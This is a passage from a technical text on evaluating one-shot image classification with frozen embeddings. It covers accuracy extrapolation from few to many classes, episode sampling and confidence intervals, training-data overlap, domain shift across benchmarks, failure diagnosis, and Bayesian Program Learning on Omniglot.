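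Lake and colleagues consider training on five alphabets the fairer test, because most people learn to read and write only one or a few. With more training data, neural networks can make fewer errors than people. In 2017, a network that repeatedly compares parts of two images reached 1.5% error when choosing among characters from the same alphabet, after training on rotated classes and on randomly stretched and shifted drawings. Machines had therefore passed people on this measure before the large frozen embeddings existed, but they had trained on far more characters than most people ever learn.

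### From five candidates to five hundred

The number of candidates can change a score even more than the training data does. When Mouchon had DINOv2 choose among 500 new classes with one example of each, accuracy was 51.6%, compared with 0.2% by chance. Five examples per class raised accuracy to 72.2%, but ten raised it only to 74.3%. This small further gain suggests that most of the remaining errors come from overlap between classes rather than a lack of examples.

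The 5-way score of 91.6% is not enough to calculate the 500-way score. A simple estimate assumes that every wrong class has the same chance p of beating the right one, independently of the others. The right class must beat four others in a 5-way problem, so (1 − p)⁴ = 0.916 and p is about 2.2%. In a 500-way problem it must beat 499 others, so the estimated score is (1 − p)⁴⁹⁹, or about 0.002%, which is a hundredth of what random guessing would achieve.

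The calculation fails because all the comparisons involve the same query and the same stored example of its class. If the query is a blurred photograph, or the stored example is unusual, many wrong classes are closer to the query than the right one. If both are typical, there may be none. The errors are therefore concentrated in a minority of queries.

Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini (2017), in *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems*, turned this into an exact formula. For a given query and stored example, let U be the chance that the right class beats one randomly chosen rival. Then

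average N-way accuracy = the average of U^(N − 1) over all queries and stored examples.

The failed calculation used the same value of U for every query. The average of a power is generally larger than the power of the average, and the gap grows with N. As a check, if the embedding carries no information, U is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the average of U^(N − 1) is 1/N, which matches the accuracy of random guessing.

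The next table compares three invented sets of queries that all give 91.6% in 5-way problems.

| How U varies between queries | 5-way | 20-way | 500-way |
|---|---|---|---|
| U is 0.978 for every query | 91.6% | 65.9% | 0.002% |
| The share of queries with U below u is u^43.6 | 91.6% | 69.7% | 8.0% |
| U is 1 for 51.6% of queries and 0.953 for the rest | 91.6% | 71.2% | 51.6% |

In the last row, the correct class's example is always the nearest for about half of the queries. For each of the others, about 23 of the 499 wrong classes have a closer example. Real queries do not divide so neatly, but matching DINOv2's two scores requires a pattern like this. The three rows differ by only about five points in a 20-way test, so one could infer little about accuracy with 500 classes even from a 20-way score.

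The two DINOv2 scores also come from different pools of classes. MiniImageNet has only 20 test classes, so a 500-way test has to use others, and Mouchon does not explain how the 500 were chosen. More or fewer of them may look alike than in miniImageNet. This makes the exact pattern uncertain, but the change of classes could hardly explain the difference between 0.002% and 51.6%.

Accuracy depends on which classes are held out, even when their number stays the same. When Vinyals and colleagues held out dog breeds instead of random ImageNet classes, Inception's 5-way accuracy was nearly 28 percentage points lower.

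Zheng and colleagues' formula assumes that the classes in each problem are a random sample from one population. Dog breeds are not such a sample if the population is all of ImageNet. The formula also requires that a class's score not depend on the other classes. One-shot lookup meets this condition if it embeds each image independently, but full context embeddings and centring on the support set both violate it.

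Under these conditions, the results of one large test also give the scores for all smaller ones. Suppose the right class ranks third in a 20-way problem, ahead of 17 of the 19 wrong classes. The query counts as an error in that problem. A 5-way problem uses only four of the 19 wrong classes. They can be chosen in 3,876 ways, and the right class ranks first in 2,380 of these, so the query would be correct in 61% of 5-way problems. Averaging this share over all queries gives the 5-way score without another test.

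Predicting accuracy on many classes from results on a few requires estimating how U is distributed, especially close to 1. Zheng and colleagues tested this on face recognition, with one stored photograph of each of 1,672 people. The best of three methods used the results for 100 people to predict the accuracy for all 1,672, with a typical error of 5.3 percentage points. With 400 people, the typical error was 2.4 points. The best method in this test was an older one, although their own did better in most of their simulations.

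They also tested ordinary trained classifiers on characters of the Telugu script. When the number of characters rose from 100 to 400, a convolutional network's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.6%, but the accuracy of a support-vector machine, an older type of classifier, fell from 75.8% to 54.5%. *Predicting Classification Accuracy When Adding New Unobserved Classes* (2020) likewise reports that how fast accuracy falls depends on both the classifier and the data. It is safest to test with as many classes as the finished system will have.

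### How researchers sample episodes

Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Oops, I Sampled it Again*, describe the usual procedure for a few-shot test:

1. Choose N classes at random from the test classes.
2. Choose k + Q images at random from each of them, and use k as stored examples and Q as queries.
3. Classify the N × Q queries and record the share that are correct.
4. Repeat for T episodes, often 600, and report the mean with the interval ± 1.96 × s/√T.

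Here s is the standard deviation of the episode scores. Dividing by √T narrows the interval as the number of episodes grows, but the interval describes only the uncertainty in the mean, not how much scores vary between individual memories.

*Predicting the Accuracy of a Few-Shot Classifier* (2020) measured a standard deviation of 5.85 points in accuracy across random 5-way 5-shot problems. Averaging over 600 problems would give a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.5 points on the mean, but if the scores are roughly normally distributed, about a third of individual problems differ from the mean by more than 5.85 points. The spread should be larger with one example per class.

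The same paper separates two causes of this spread. It keeps five classes fixed and draws new examples of them 500 times, then keeps the examples of each class fixed and draws new sets of classes. An engineer can do the same with a one-shot memory. If most of the spread comes from the examples, replacing them with more typical ones may help. If it comes from the classes, some of them are probably too similar for the embedding to separate.

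Some choices of stored examples give very low accuracy. *On sensitivity of meta-learning to support data* (2021) searched through 400 images per class for the stored examples that gave the lowest and highest accuracy. In one test with ten examples per class, average accuracy was 60.5%, while the worst choice gave 9.5% and the best 77.0%. Random sampling would almost never produce the worst choice, so this result shows how bad a memory can be rather than how bad it usually is. *Worst Case Matters for Few-Shot Recognition* (2022) instead took the worst of 500 random episodes and found that its accuracy was still far below the average. The paper proposes reporting this worst-case accuracy because the users of a product care about the memory they actually have.

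Tests with very few episodes can rank systems in the wrong order. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (2026) drew one-shot problems from EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, and retrained a small DINOv2 network on each. Accuracy ranged from under 50% to over 80% depending on the images drawn. Earlier comparisons of pretrained networks often used one draw or about three, and according to the paper, a different random seed could completely change their rankings.

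### Episodes, queries and reused images

More queries per episode reduce the uncertainty only up to a point. *Tiny models from tiny data* (2024) treats each query as a coin toss whose odds of success differ between episodes. If a is the average accuracy, σ the standard deviation of the true accuracy between episodes, Q the total number of queries in an episode and T the number of episodes, then

variance of the mean = ( σ² + (a(1 − a) − σ²)/Q ) / T.

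If a is 90%, σ is 6 points and T is 600, the interval on the mean is ±0.67 points with 25 queries per episode, ±0.55 with 75, and ±0.48 with unlimited queries. The σ² term remains because extra queries make the estimate for each memory more precise but don't add more memories to the sample. Four times as many episodes would halve the interval in all three cases.

The confidence interval can be misleadingly narrow because random episodes reuse the same images. Lafargue and colleagues tested five-way five-shot problems with 15 queries per class, which take 100 images each. One of their datasets has only 840 test images of textures, so 600 episodes use each image about 71 times. The usual interval for a classifier on DINO embeddings was ±0.5 points. When they allowed each image to appear only once, which left room for just a few episodes, it was ±4.7. The narrower interval shows how much the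 result might vary if the test were repeated on the same 840 images, and the wider one shows how much it might vary on new images of the same kind. On a dataset of about 150,000 images, the usual interval was wider (±0.72) than the one without repeated images (±0.60), because the dataset had room for many more than 600 separate episodes.

The same problem affects miniImageNet. Its 20 test classes have 12,000 images in total. A 5-way one-shot episode with 15 queries per class uses 80 images, so only 150 episodes fit without reusing an image. Even those episodes would all draw on the same 20 classes, which are a small sample of the things people photograph.

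Lafargue and colleagues recommend testing two systems on the same episodes and averaging the differences in their scores. Episodes that are hard for one system tend to be hard for the other, so much of the variation cancels. In one example with traffic signs, the two systems' scores had a correlation of 0.675. If both systems' scores vary equally, this makes the interval on their difference 43% narrower than with separate episodes. Across 135 comparisons without reused images, pairing raised the number with a clear winner from 57 to 94. In one comparison on traffic signs, the usual method found DINO with retraining better than CLIP with prototypes, but the paired test found the opposite.

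They also found that for one-shot tests without reused images, using one query per class instead of the usual 15 gives the narrowest confidence interval. This leaves enough images for more episodes, each of which tests a new set of stored examples.

When only one example is available, prototypes on frozen DINOv2 embeddings lose little or no accuracy compared with retraining the whole network on each support set, and they need much less computation. In paired one-shot tests on nine datasets, the differences ranged from 0.9 points in favour of prototypes to 1.8 points in favour of retraining, and most were too small to be conclusive.

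Random sampling can also put near-copies of the query into the memory. *Cross-polarization pairing for label-free few-shot thin-section classification* (2026) classifies microscope images of thin slices of rock. With an ImageNet network and one stored image per class, accuracy was 89.5% when the test sampled images freely and 85.0% when stored images and queries came from different slides. With five stored images per class, the figures were 97.3% and 86.4%. Presumably, the larger memory is more likely to contain an image from the query's own slide. On this evidence, most of the apparent gain from extra examples came from recognising the slide rather than the type of rock.

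### Whether the classes are new

A frozen embedding raises a further doubt, because the network may have trained on the test classes or even the test images. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* summarises what the developers of DINOv2 and DINOv3 have documented about their training data. DINOv2's developers started with curated datasets and collected web images that resembled them. The curated datasets included the training images of ImageNet and of eight of the other ten datasets in the paper's test. The developers then removed near-duplicates of the test and validation images of standard benchmarks. DINOv3's developers also collected images that resembled chosen datasets, but they did not list those datasets or document removing any duplicates.

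This matters for miniImageNet, whose test classes have 600 photographs each. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 per class, so most of the 600 must come from ImageNet's training images. Removing duplicates of validation and test images would not have removed copies of these. DINOv2's training data also includes web images chosen partly because they resembled ImageNet's training photographs. The 91.6% therefore measures accuracy on classes that are new to the memory but were almost certainly in the embedding's training data.

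DINOv2 did not receive the class names during this training, so the test still requires it to connect one label with the right group of photographs. But it could learn from many unlabelled photographs what varies within such a group. Similarly, a child who has seen giraffes for years without hearing their name can learn the word "giraffe" from one picture much more easily than a child who has never seen one.

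The effect of familiarity is hard to measure for networks this large. The random ImageNet split of Vinyals and colleagues gives a rough idea for an older system, Matching Networks, which scored 97.0% on its training classes and 93.2% on the 118 classes removed from training. The error rate was more than twice as high on the removed classes. The training classes did have labels, which probably made the difference larger. But random removal left many close relatives of the removed classes in the training data, which made the difference smaller than it would be for a wholly unfamiliar kind of object.

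Web-SSL is a self-supervised network whose training images were not chosen for their resemblance to benchmarks. In the test on eleven datasets without class names, it scored 51.3% with one example per class, while DINOv2, a smaller network, scored 57.6%. With 16 examples per class, Web-SSL scored 82.0% and DINOv2 83.6%. We would expect the gap to shrink like this if familiar images help most when labelled examples are scarce, but the two networks differ in other ways too, so the choice of training images may not be the reason.

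Engineers who train their own embedding can leave the test classes and closely related ones out of the training data. Those who use someone else's embedding can test it on photographs taken after its training data were collected. The network can't have trained on those photographs, but it may have trained on many others of the same classes.

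## Testing on different kinds of data

The easiest case for a one-shot system is new classes from the same kind of data its embedding was trained on. An engineer may instead want to use an embedding trained on web photographs to sort satellite images or ultrasound scans. This difference between the training data and the data to be classified is called a *domain shift*. One-shot accuracy may barely drop or may fall almost to chance, depending on the shift and the classes.

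### Dogs and digits

The mildest test uses the same kind of photograph but removes a whole branch of related classes from training. Vinyals and colleagues did this with the 118 dog classes of ImageNet. The table compares their 5-way one-shot results on dog breeds with their results on 118 classes removed at random.

| System | Random classes | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 42.0% | 41.4% |
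| Inception embeddings | 87.6% | 59.8% |
| Matching Networks | 93.2% | 58.8% |
| Classifier trained on every class | about 99% | about 99% |

Matching Networks lost their advantage over the plain Inception embeddings when tested on dogs. Vinyals and colleagues attributed this to training episodes that seldom contained similar classes. They expected episodes of similar classes to help, but left testing this to future work.

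Their explanation accounts for the lost advantage over Inception, but not for the much larger drop in both systems. The plain Inception embeddings involved no episodes and still lost 28 points. The classifier in the last row had trained on labelled dogs and was almost never wrong, so the photographs contain enough information to separate the breeds. The most likely cause is supervision collapse, since training without dogs did little to make the network preserve the differences between breeds.

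Moving to another dataset of the same sort is a slightly larger shift. Vinyals and colleagues trained their network on Omniglot characters and tested it on the ten digits of MNIST, with one stored drawing of each digit. Matching Networks scored 72%, the Siamese network 70%, and an ordinary classifier's embeddings 63%, where chance is 10%.

These scores are low for such a small change. Matching Networks were wrong on 28% of queries here, compared with 6.2% on 20-way Omniglot problems, even though those have twice as many candidates. Their lead over the ordinary classifier also shrank from 24 points to 9. Part of the difference may come from the digits. For example, some people write a 7 with a crossbar and some without, and one stored drawing can show only one form.

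### Meta-Dataset

*Meta-Dataset* (Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) combines ten image collections into one test. Eight, including ImageNet, Omniglot, and sets of birds, aircraft and flowers, supply both training classes and new classes for testing. The other two, traffic signs and the everyday objects of MSCOCO, are used only for testing.

The problems are meant to be more realistic than the usual five-way ones. Each uses classes from a single collection, usually between 5 and 50 classes. A class can have from 1 to 100 labelled examples, and the number varies between classes in the same problem. The scores below are therefore few-shot rather than one-shot results. For ImageNet, the classes in each problem come from one branch of the class hierarchy, so some problems contain only closely related classes, much as Vinyals and colleagues had suggested for training. Among the training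 classes, problems with more closely related classes were harder, but the test branch was too small to show a trend.

One of the systems is plain nearest-neighbour lookup on an ordinary classifier's embeddings. Triantafillou and colleagues trained the classifier once on ImageNet alone and once on the training classes of all eight collections. They also tried fitting a new output layer to each problem's labelled examples, with the option of adjusting the whole network too.

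| New classes from | Lookup, ImageNet training | Lookup, training on eight collections | New output layer, ImageNet training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot | 37.1% | 74.6% | 60.9% |
| Quick Draw (sketches) | 32.1% | 44.9% | 42.6% |
| Aircraft | 46.8% | 65.0% | 68.7% |
| Birds | 50.1% | 66.4% | 57.3% |
| Flowers | 83.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Textures | 66.4% | 63.6% | 69.1% |
| Traffic signs | 44.6% | 40.1% | 66.8% |
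| MSCOCO | 30.4% | 29.6% | 34.9% |

(The rows are not comparable with one another, because the number of candidates differs between collections.)

Training on other classes from the same collection doubled the lookup's accuracy on Omniglot and raised it by 16 to 18 points on birds and aircraft. It made no real difference for flowers, where accuracy was already high with ImageNet training. The extra variety did not help on the two collections absent from training, and accuracy on traffic signs fell by 4.5 points. More varied training data therefore helped mainly when it included the kind of image being tested. This pattern did not hold for every system, as Matching Networks improved on traffic signs from 47.8% to 55.6%.

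Fitting a new output layer raised accuracy on traffic signs by 22 points without any new training images. This advantage depends on having enough labels. Triantafillou and colleagues found that prototypes did best when a class had very few examples but soon stopped improving, while systems that retrained on the labelled examples gained more from each additional one. The best system overall started from the prototypes and then took a few gradient steps on the labelled examples.

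When the episodic systems began from weights trained on ImageNet, they usually did better on photographs of birds, flowers and fungi, but worse on the drawings in Omniglot and Quick Draw. Later researchers added MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which brought the number of collections reserved for testing to five, according to *Cross-domain Few-shot Learning with Task-specific Adapters* (2021).

### From leaves to chest X-rays

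Nearly all of Meta-Dataset consists of photographs or drawings of objects. Guo, Codella and colleagues (2019) wanted to test on images from other instruments. In *A Broader Study of Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning*, they trained on ImageNet photographs and tested on four collections, which they ordered by three properties of ordinary photographs: perspective, natural content and colour.

The table also includes results from *Florence* (2021), a paper on a large network trained on images and text. *Florence* adapted the network to each five-way problem, so these scores do not come from a lookup.

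| Images | Perspective | Natural scene | Colour | 5 examples per class | 50 examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased crop leaves | yes | yes | yes | 97.7% | 99.6% |
| Satellite images | no | yes | yes | 90.0% | 97.1% |
| Skin lesions | no | no | yes | 57.1% | 78.3% |
| Chest X-rays | no | no | no | 29.3% | 42.8% |

Guo and colleagues found the same order with the methods of their time. They also found that every system trained on episodes did worse than an ordinary classifier retrained on the labelled examples, by 12.8% in average accuracy. Some did worse than a network with random weights. The newest episodic systems did worse than older ones, and a technique designed for changes of domain lost the advantage it had shown on photographs. These results count against the idea that training on episodes teaches a general skill of learning from few examples. What these systems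 learned was useful mostly on images like those they were trained on.

It is less certain that distance from photographs causes the drop in accuracy. With only four collections, the order could also reflect how hard the classes are to separate. Anyone can easily tell a diseased tomato leaf from a healthy maize leaf, but signs of disease in an X-ray can be hard even for a specialist to see. Guo and colleagues note that people have trouble learning new categories in dermatology and radiology.

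The benchmark is still used, for example in *Interpretable Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning with Rectified Target-Domain Local Alignment* (2026). The clearest recent one-shot results come from *Query-Conditioned Prototype Adaptation for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning*, which keeps one embedding frozen and changes only the steps after it. The embedding is a small vision transformer trained with labels on the full ImageNet collection. The targets are birds, satellite images and a larger set of skin lesions, with 1,500 five-way problems for each.

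| Target | Prototypes, 1 example | Prototypes, 5 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 93.3% | 97.9% |
| Satellite images | 62.1% | 82.8% |
| Skin lesions | 28.4% | 38.9% |

One example is nearly enough to classify birds, although the embedding may have been trained on many of the same species. On skin lesions, the lookup is only 8 points better than guessing, so a modern embedding has not removed the problem Guo and colleagues described. Even with five examples, the average skin-lesion query was slightly closer to the nearest wrong prototype than to the right one.

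The paper then tests whether a more sophisticated comparison can make up for an unsuitable embedding. A small transformer, trained on miniImageNet, adjusts the query and the stored examples together before the system measures distances. With one example per class, this raised accuracy by 2.1 points on satellite images and 0.2 on birds, but lowered it by 0.2 on skin lesions. With five examples per class, average accuracy was slightly lower with the transformer than without it on all three.

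The effects are small because the adjustment's new errors offset most or all of its corrections. In one-shot problems, it corrected 6.2 of every 100 answers on satellite images and made 4.2 correct answers wrong. On skin lesions, the figures were 1.9 and 2.1. Most of these changes were to queries that were almost equally close to two classes. The adjustment can change which class is closest in such cases, but it cannot supply a distinction that the embedding lacks. Training it on images with altered colours and other simulated shifts did not improve it.

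### Specialist images with plenty of labels

Several recent tests in specialist fields use far more than one labelled example per class. They can show whether the embedding is good enough that a lookup could work, but they don't measure one-shot accuracy.

The clearest negative result concerns fetal ultrasound. Sonographers measure a fetus's head in standard slices through the brain. Conti, Rosati and colleagues (2025) tried to tell three of these slices apart in *Challenging DINOv3 Foundation Model under Low Inter-Class Variability*. One of the three, the transventricular slice, lies between the other two and shares landmarks with both. The team trained a linear classifier on frozen DINOv3 embeddings, using the full labelled training set. They measured its performance by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the classifier finds most images of a class and gives few others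 the same label.

With DINOv3's original weights, learned from web images, the average F1 was 0.60 for the small version of the network, 0.53 for the medium one and 0.55 for the large one. The large network scored 0.13 on the transventricular slice, because the classifier assigned most of these images to one of the neighbouring slices. One-shot lookup on the same embeddings would almost certainly do worse, since even a classifier trained with plenty of labels could not reliably tell these slices apart.

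When Conti and colleagues instead trained DINOv3 on about 188,000 ultrasound images, without using the labels, the scores rose to between 0.69 and 0.74. They note that DINOv3 had transferred well to medical images in earlier work, but mainly on tasks where the classes were clearly different, such as separate organs.

In the mollusc test of *ShellfishNet*, the networks trained on 32,143 labelled photographs of the same 100 classes they were later tested on. Copying the label of the nearest training photograph then worked as well as using the networks' own classifiers. Lookup scored 83.0% with DINOv2, compared with 82.7% for its classifier, and 84.3% with MaxViT, the best network, compared with 84.4%. So after enough training on the domain, lookup loses almost no accuracy, at least with about 320 stored photographs per class.

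A high score with so many stored photographs does not mean that one per class would be enough, because the nearest photograph can usually be right even when a class is scattered across the embedding in small clusters. *ShellfishNet* also ranks all the photographs by their closeness to each query and measures how consistently those of the query's class come first, with 100% for a perfect ranking. The networks iBOT and SigLIP2 were nearly equal by nearest photograph (78.8% and 78.2%) but scored 47.4% and 64.4% on the full ranking. SigLIP2 would probably be the safer choice for a memory with one random photograph per class, because a typical member of the class is more likely to be close to the query.

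Lookup can also be useful when classes differ in something other than what the pictures show. In *Supervised Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection and Attribution*, Álvarez Urueña, Huertas Tato and Camacho (2025) used it to separate real photographs from AI-generated images. They trained the embedding on real photographs and the output of a single generator, ProGAN. The memory held 150 images per class, including images from eight generators that the embedding had not been trained on, and each query received the majority label of its 11 nearest neighbours. Accuracy averaged 91.3%, where chance is 50%, and ranged from 86.8% to 96.5% across generators.

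Naming the generator was much harder, and the same embedding had an average F1 of 32%. Embeddings trained on real images and the output of three of the eight generators did better, but one that scored 97% on the generators it was trained on scored 52% on the others. It scored 95% on the generator Glide, but 32% and 36% on two versions of Stable Diffusion. Adding generators to the memory was easy, but the embedding did not always represent how their images differed.

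### An embedding trained without photographs

All these tests leave some doubt about what the embedding had already learned, because web images include birds, satellite views and even medical scans. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained their embedding on program-drawn images so that every real photograph could be deleted, and this also removes the doubt.

To make the programs' abstract patterns more varied, the researchers divided one pattern into regions of similar colour and used these regions as a stencil for combining two other patterns. They then blended some of the results. They trained a small vision transformer on these images with the DINO method, using the training settings that had worked best for ImageNet, which if anything put the artificial images at a disadvantage.

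The researchers compared this network with identical ones trained on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of scene photographs. All scores are for nearest-neighbour classification, with a training set of the relevant classes in the memory.

| Test images | Random weights | Program-drawn images | Places | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 11.2% | 75.2% | 59.5% | 83.4% |
| Birds | 1.9% | 27.1% | 19.1% | 55.2% |
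| Food | 5.3% | 48.7% | 47.8% | 64.5% |
| ImageNet | 1.8% | 37.9% | 47.3% | 68.9% |
| Chest X-rays, pneumonia or not | 84.5% | 96.6% | 96.2% | 95.2% |
| Skin lesions | 67.5% | 81.4% | 81.0% | 82.1% |
| Tissue under the microscope | 73.1% | 98.6% | 98.2% | 98.3% |
| Organs in CT scans | 68.9% | 81.5% | 92.6% | 93.8% |

The network trained without photographs did better on flowers, birds and food than the network trained on Places, a dataset of scenes. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that the Places network uses capacity to learn associations between the contents of scenes, which don't help it tell flowers apart. The Places network's advantage on ImageNet is consistent with this explanation, because many ImageNet objects also appear in photographs of rooms and streets.

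Training on relevant photographs still made a large difference. The ImageNet network was 8 points better on flowers and 28 points better on birds. A plausible reason for the larger gap on birds is that flowers can be identified largely by colour and texture, while similar birds may differ only in small parts such as the bill, which the network has to find in any pose.

The X-ray, skin and tissue tests can't show much about which training is better, so they are weak evidence for the artificial images. All three trained networks score within about 1.5 points of each other on these tests, and an untrained network with random weights got 84.5% of the X-rays right, partly because there are only two classes. The networks differ more on the CT scans, where both kinds of photograph gave much better embeddings than the drawn patterns.

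Guo and colleagues ranked chest X-rays as the least like photographs of all their images. Yet in this test, a lookup classified 96.6% of X-rays correctly using an embedding trained on neither X-rays nor photographs. The task was far easier than theirs because it had two classes and many stored examples, but the result shows that an unfamiliar kind of image is not enough by itself to make a lookup fail.

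The program-trained embedding also matches human judgements of image similarity fairly well. In a test where people had judged which of two images was more similar to a third, the best version of the embedding gave the same answer 82.4% of the time. The Places network matched people's answers 83.3% of the time, which is not a statistically significant difference, and the ImageNet network matched them 87.3% of the time.

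The embedding's main weakness is that it gives parts of one object unrelated vectors, as in the earlier example of the dial. This hurt most when the researchers labelled regions of an image by looking them up in a large memory, because a part of one object often matched a similar-looking part of another. The results were better when the memory held only one image with the object marked on it, and the network could then find the same kind of object in a new picture. The researchers show this in sample images but give no accuracy figures.

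The experiment rules out earlier training on the test classes as an explanation for the scores, since the network had never processed a photograph. But the scores depend on a large memory, with about 1,300 photographs per class for ImageNet, so they don't show how well the method would work with a single example. Some knowledge of the visual world may also have entered through the design, because people wrote the programs and compared several sets of them by their accuracy on photographs.

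### Diagnosing a failure

When a lookup does badly on a new kind of data, the likely cause is that the embedding gives weight to the wrong features, the classes are too alike, or the stored example is untypical of its class. Each needs a different remedy, and an engineer with some extra labelled images can usually identify the cause.

| Check | Untypical stored example | Wrong features | Classes too alike |
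|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the stored examples with others | Accuracy changes a lot | Little change | Little change |
| Store five examples per class | Large gain | Small gain | Small gain |
| Fit a linear classifier with many labels | High accuracy | High if useful features are present but outweighed, low if they are missing | Low accuracy |
| Train the network on the new domain | Not needed | Large gain | Small gain |

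The frozen transformer's one-shot and five-shot results illustrate the second check. On satellite images, the error fell from 38% with one example to 17% with five, so more than half of the one-shot errors came from relying on a single image. On skin lesions, it fell only from 72% to 61%. Most of the errors there must come from the embedding or the classes, and choosing a better stored example would not fix them.

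The first check needs many repetitions, because some variation is normal. *Label-efficient underwater image classification with logistic regression on frozen foundation model embeddings* tested 20 categories of marine life with one labelled photograph of each. Over 100 random choices of photographs, a linear classifier on DINOv3 embeddings averaged 56.2% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 8.1 points. Two engineers with the same system could easily get 50% and 65% only because they had labelled different photographs.

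A linear classifier can learn to ignore parts of the embedding, so it helps show whether features are missing or only outweighed by others. On ImageNet, the network trained on program-drawn images scored 47.3% with a linear classifier and 37.9% with a lookup, so the embedding held some useful information that the lookup could not use. With an earlier version of the programs, blending the training images raised lookup accuracy by 4.7 points but linear accuracy by only 1.7. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues infer that blending mainly removed bad features, which a linear classifier could already ignore.

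If even the linear classifier fails, the images may not contain the distinction, or the embedding may have missed it. The ultrasound slices had seemed inseparable in DINOv3's embedding, but further training raised the score considerably, so the original embedding had missed a difference that was there. Álvarez Urueña and colleagues also trained an embedding on all eight image generators, but two versions of Stable Diffusion and a similar system called Wukong still overlapped. One version of Stable Diffusion is a small update of the other, and their images may be too alike for this method. A failure after further training is weaker evidence than a success, because a different network might still find a difference.

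For skin lesions, the evidence suggests that the features are the main problem. The adapted *Florence* network reached 78.3% with 50 examples per class, which would be impossible if the classes looked the same. The comparison is only a rough guide, because that network was much larger and the collection was slightly different.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to add more examples, and the first few help the most. In the underwater test, a second photograph per category raised average accuracy from 56.2% to 68.5%, and five raised it to 78.2%. Going from five to thirteen added another 5 points, and using the whole training set gave 91.8%. Accuracy also varied less, with the standard deviation falling from 8.1 points with one photograph per category to 3.6 with five.

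How the system uses the additional examples affects its accuracy. In one trained version of the query-adjusting transformer, with five examples per class, averaging the examples into a prototype gave 82.3% accuracy on satellite images, while copying the label of the closest single example gave 77.5%. The gap was 3 points on skin lesions and half a point on birds. Averaging seems most useful when individual examples are unreliable.

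If the embedding is the problem, storing more examples helps only slowly. Álvarez Urueña and colleagues increased the stored images per generator from 150 to 5,000, far beyond the few-shot range. The embedding that was worst at identifying generators gained just over 12 points. One trained on all the generators gained 2, because it had much less room to improve.

Retraining the network on the labelled examples has had mixed results. It did better than episodic systems on the benchmark of Guo and colleagues, and it greatly improved accuracy on traffic signs in Meta-Dataset. Guo and colleagues report in their supplement that this retraining changed the first layer of the network most. First layers usually respond to simple features such as edges and patches of colour, so even these may need adjusting in an unfamiliar domain. One image per class provides very little data for that adjustment,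 which may be why Lafargue and colleagues found almost no benefit from retraining in one-shot problems. Even with the full labelled set of ultrasound images, retraining all of DINOv3's weights from their original values gave an F1 of only 0.52, compared with 0.73 when the network had first trained on unlabelled ultrasound images.

Unlabelled images from the new domain are often easy to get. For example, a hospital may have thousands of scans that nobody has annotated. *Self-training for Few-shot Transfer Across Extreme Task Differences* (2020) develops a way to train on such images and tests it on the benchmark of Guo and colleagues, with one or five labelled examples per class. This kind of training does not always work. *FHIST* (2022), a benchmark of microscope images of tissue, describes a self-supervised method that was very promising on non-medical images but brought little improvement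 on chest X-rays.

The unlabelled images apparently don't have to show the classes that the system will later distinguish. About 95% of the ultrasound images that Conti and colleagues used for the additional training were views of the abdomen, yet the system became better at classifying brain slices. The network probably learned features common to all ultrasound images, such as speckled texture and the shadows behind bone.

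## Judging whether a lookup has learned a concept

Every score so far measures only the ability to choose the right label from a list. A person who learns an unfamiliar character from one drawing can also write it, split it into strokes, and make up another character that would suit the same alphabet. Lake and colleagues built Omniglot to test these abilities together, and they object to ordinary classifiers because they only classify.

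The objection clearly applies to a nearest-neighbour lookup, which can compare a stored vector with other vectors but cannot turn it back into a drawing. Lake and colleagues wrote in their 2019 progress report that learning to tell classes apart is not a plausible account of human concepts, "at least not on its own". They also complained that researchers preferred breadth to depth. Vinyals and colleagues, for example, tested Matching Networks on three kinds of data, but only for classification.

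The Omniglot challenge has five tasks, and a single model is supposed to do them all:

1. Find another drawing of a new character, given one example.
2. Draw new examples of that character.
3. Split a drawing into strokes, in a plausible order.
4. Invent new characters for an alphabet, given a few of its characters.
5. Invent new characters freely.

### How Bayesian Program Learning works

Where a lookup stores a vector, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL) stores a small program for drawing the character. Running the program twice gives two slightly different drawings, much as a person never writes a letter the same way twice. The model separates the *plan* of a character, which is the same for everyone who writes it, from the *pen movements* of one particular drawing:

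P(plan, movements, image) = P(plan) × P(movements | plan) × P(image | movements).

It produces a drawing in four steps:

1. It picks a number of strokes, with probabilities that match the characters it learned from.
2. It builds each stroke, from pen down to pen up, out of short movements separated by brief pauses. The movements come from a library, and the choice of each one depends on the one before.
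3. It picks a relation for each new stroke. The stroke can start independently of the others, at the beginning or end of an earlier stroke, or somewhere along one.
4. It varies the shape and size of the movements a little, shifts and rescales the whole character, and turns the pen's path into ink.

A capital T, for example, has a horizontal stroke and a vertical stroke that starts halfway along it. The model learns its probabilities from the images and recorded pen paths of 30 alphabets. *One-shot learning by inverting a compositional causal process* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2013) described an earlier version with a library of 1,000 movements.

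To learn a new character, BPL has to infer the pen strokes from the image alone. The 2013 version thins the lines to a width of one pixel and treats them as a network of paths and junctions. It traces this network in many random ways, then keeps the five most probable programs for drawing the character. There is usually more than one candidate. For example, an L could be one stroke with a corner or two strokes that meet.

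To compare a second image with the first, BPL keeps the five plans and fits new pen movements to the second image. In simplified form,

score = log( w₁ P(new image | plan 1) + ... + w₅ P(new image | plan 5) ),

where w₁ to w₅ are the probabilities of the five plans, given the first image. Suppose the one-stroke plan for the L has a weight of 0.9 and the two-stroke plan 0.1, and someone else's L has a small gap at the corner. The log-probability of this drawing might be −700 under the first plan and −650 under the second. The score is then about −652, almost all of it from the less likely plan, because one good explanation of both images is enough. In a real example that Lake and colleagues published, the matching drawing scored −646, and drawings of two other characters scored −1,276 and −1,794.

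In a 20-way problem, BPL computes such a score for each of the 20 stored characters and picks the highest. This is still a search for the nearest stored example, but BPL differs from an ordinary lookup in what it stores and how it measures similarity. The 2013 version also runs the comparison in reverse, fitting the query's plans to the stored image, and divides the result by the stored image's own probability. Without that division, a simple character such as a single line would fit many queries fairly well and could become a hub.

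### Drawings by people and by the program

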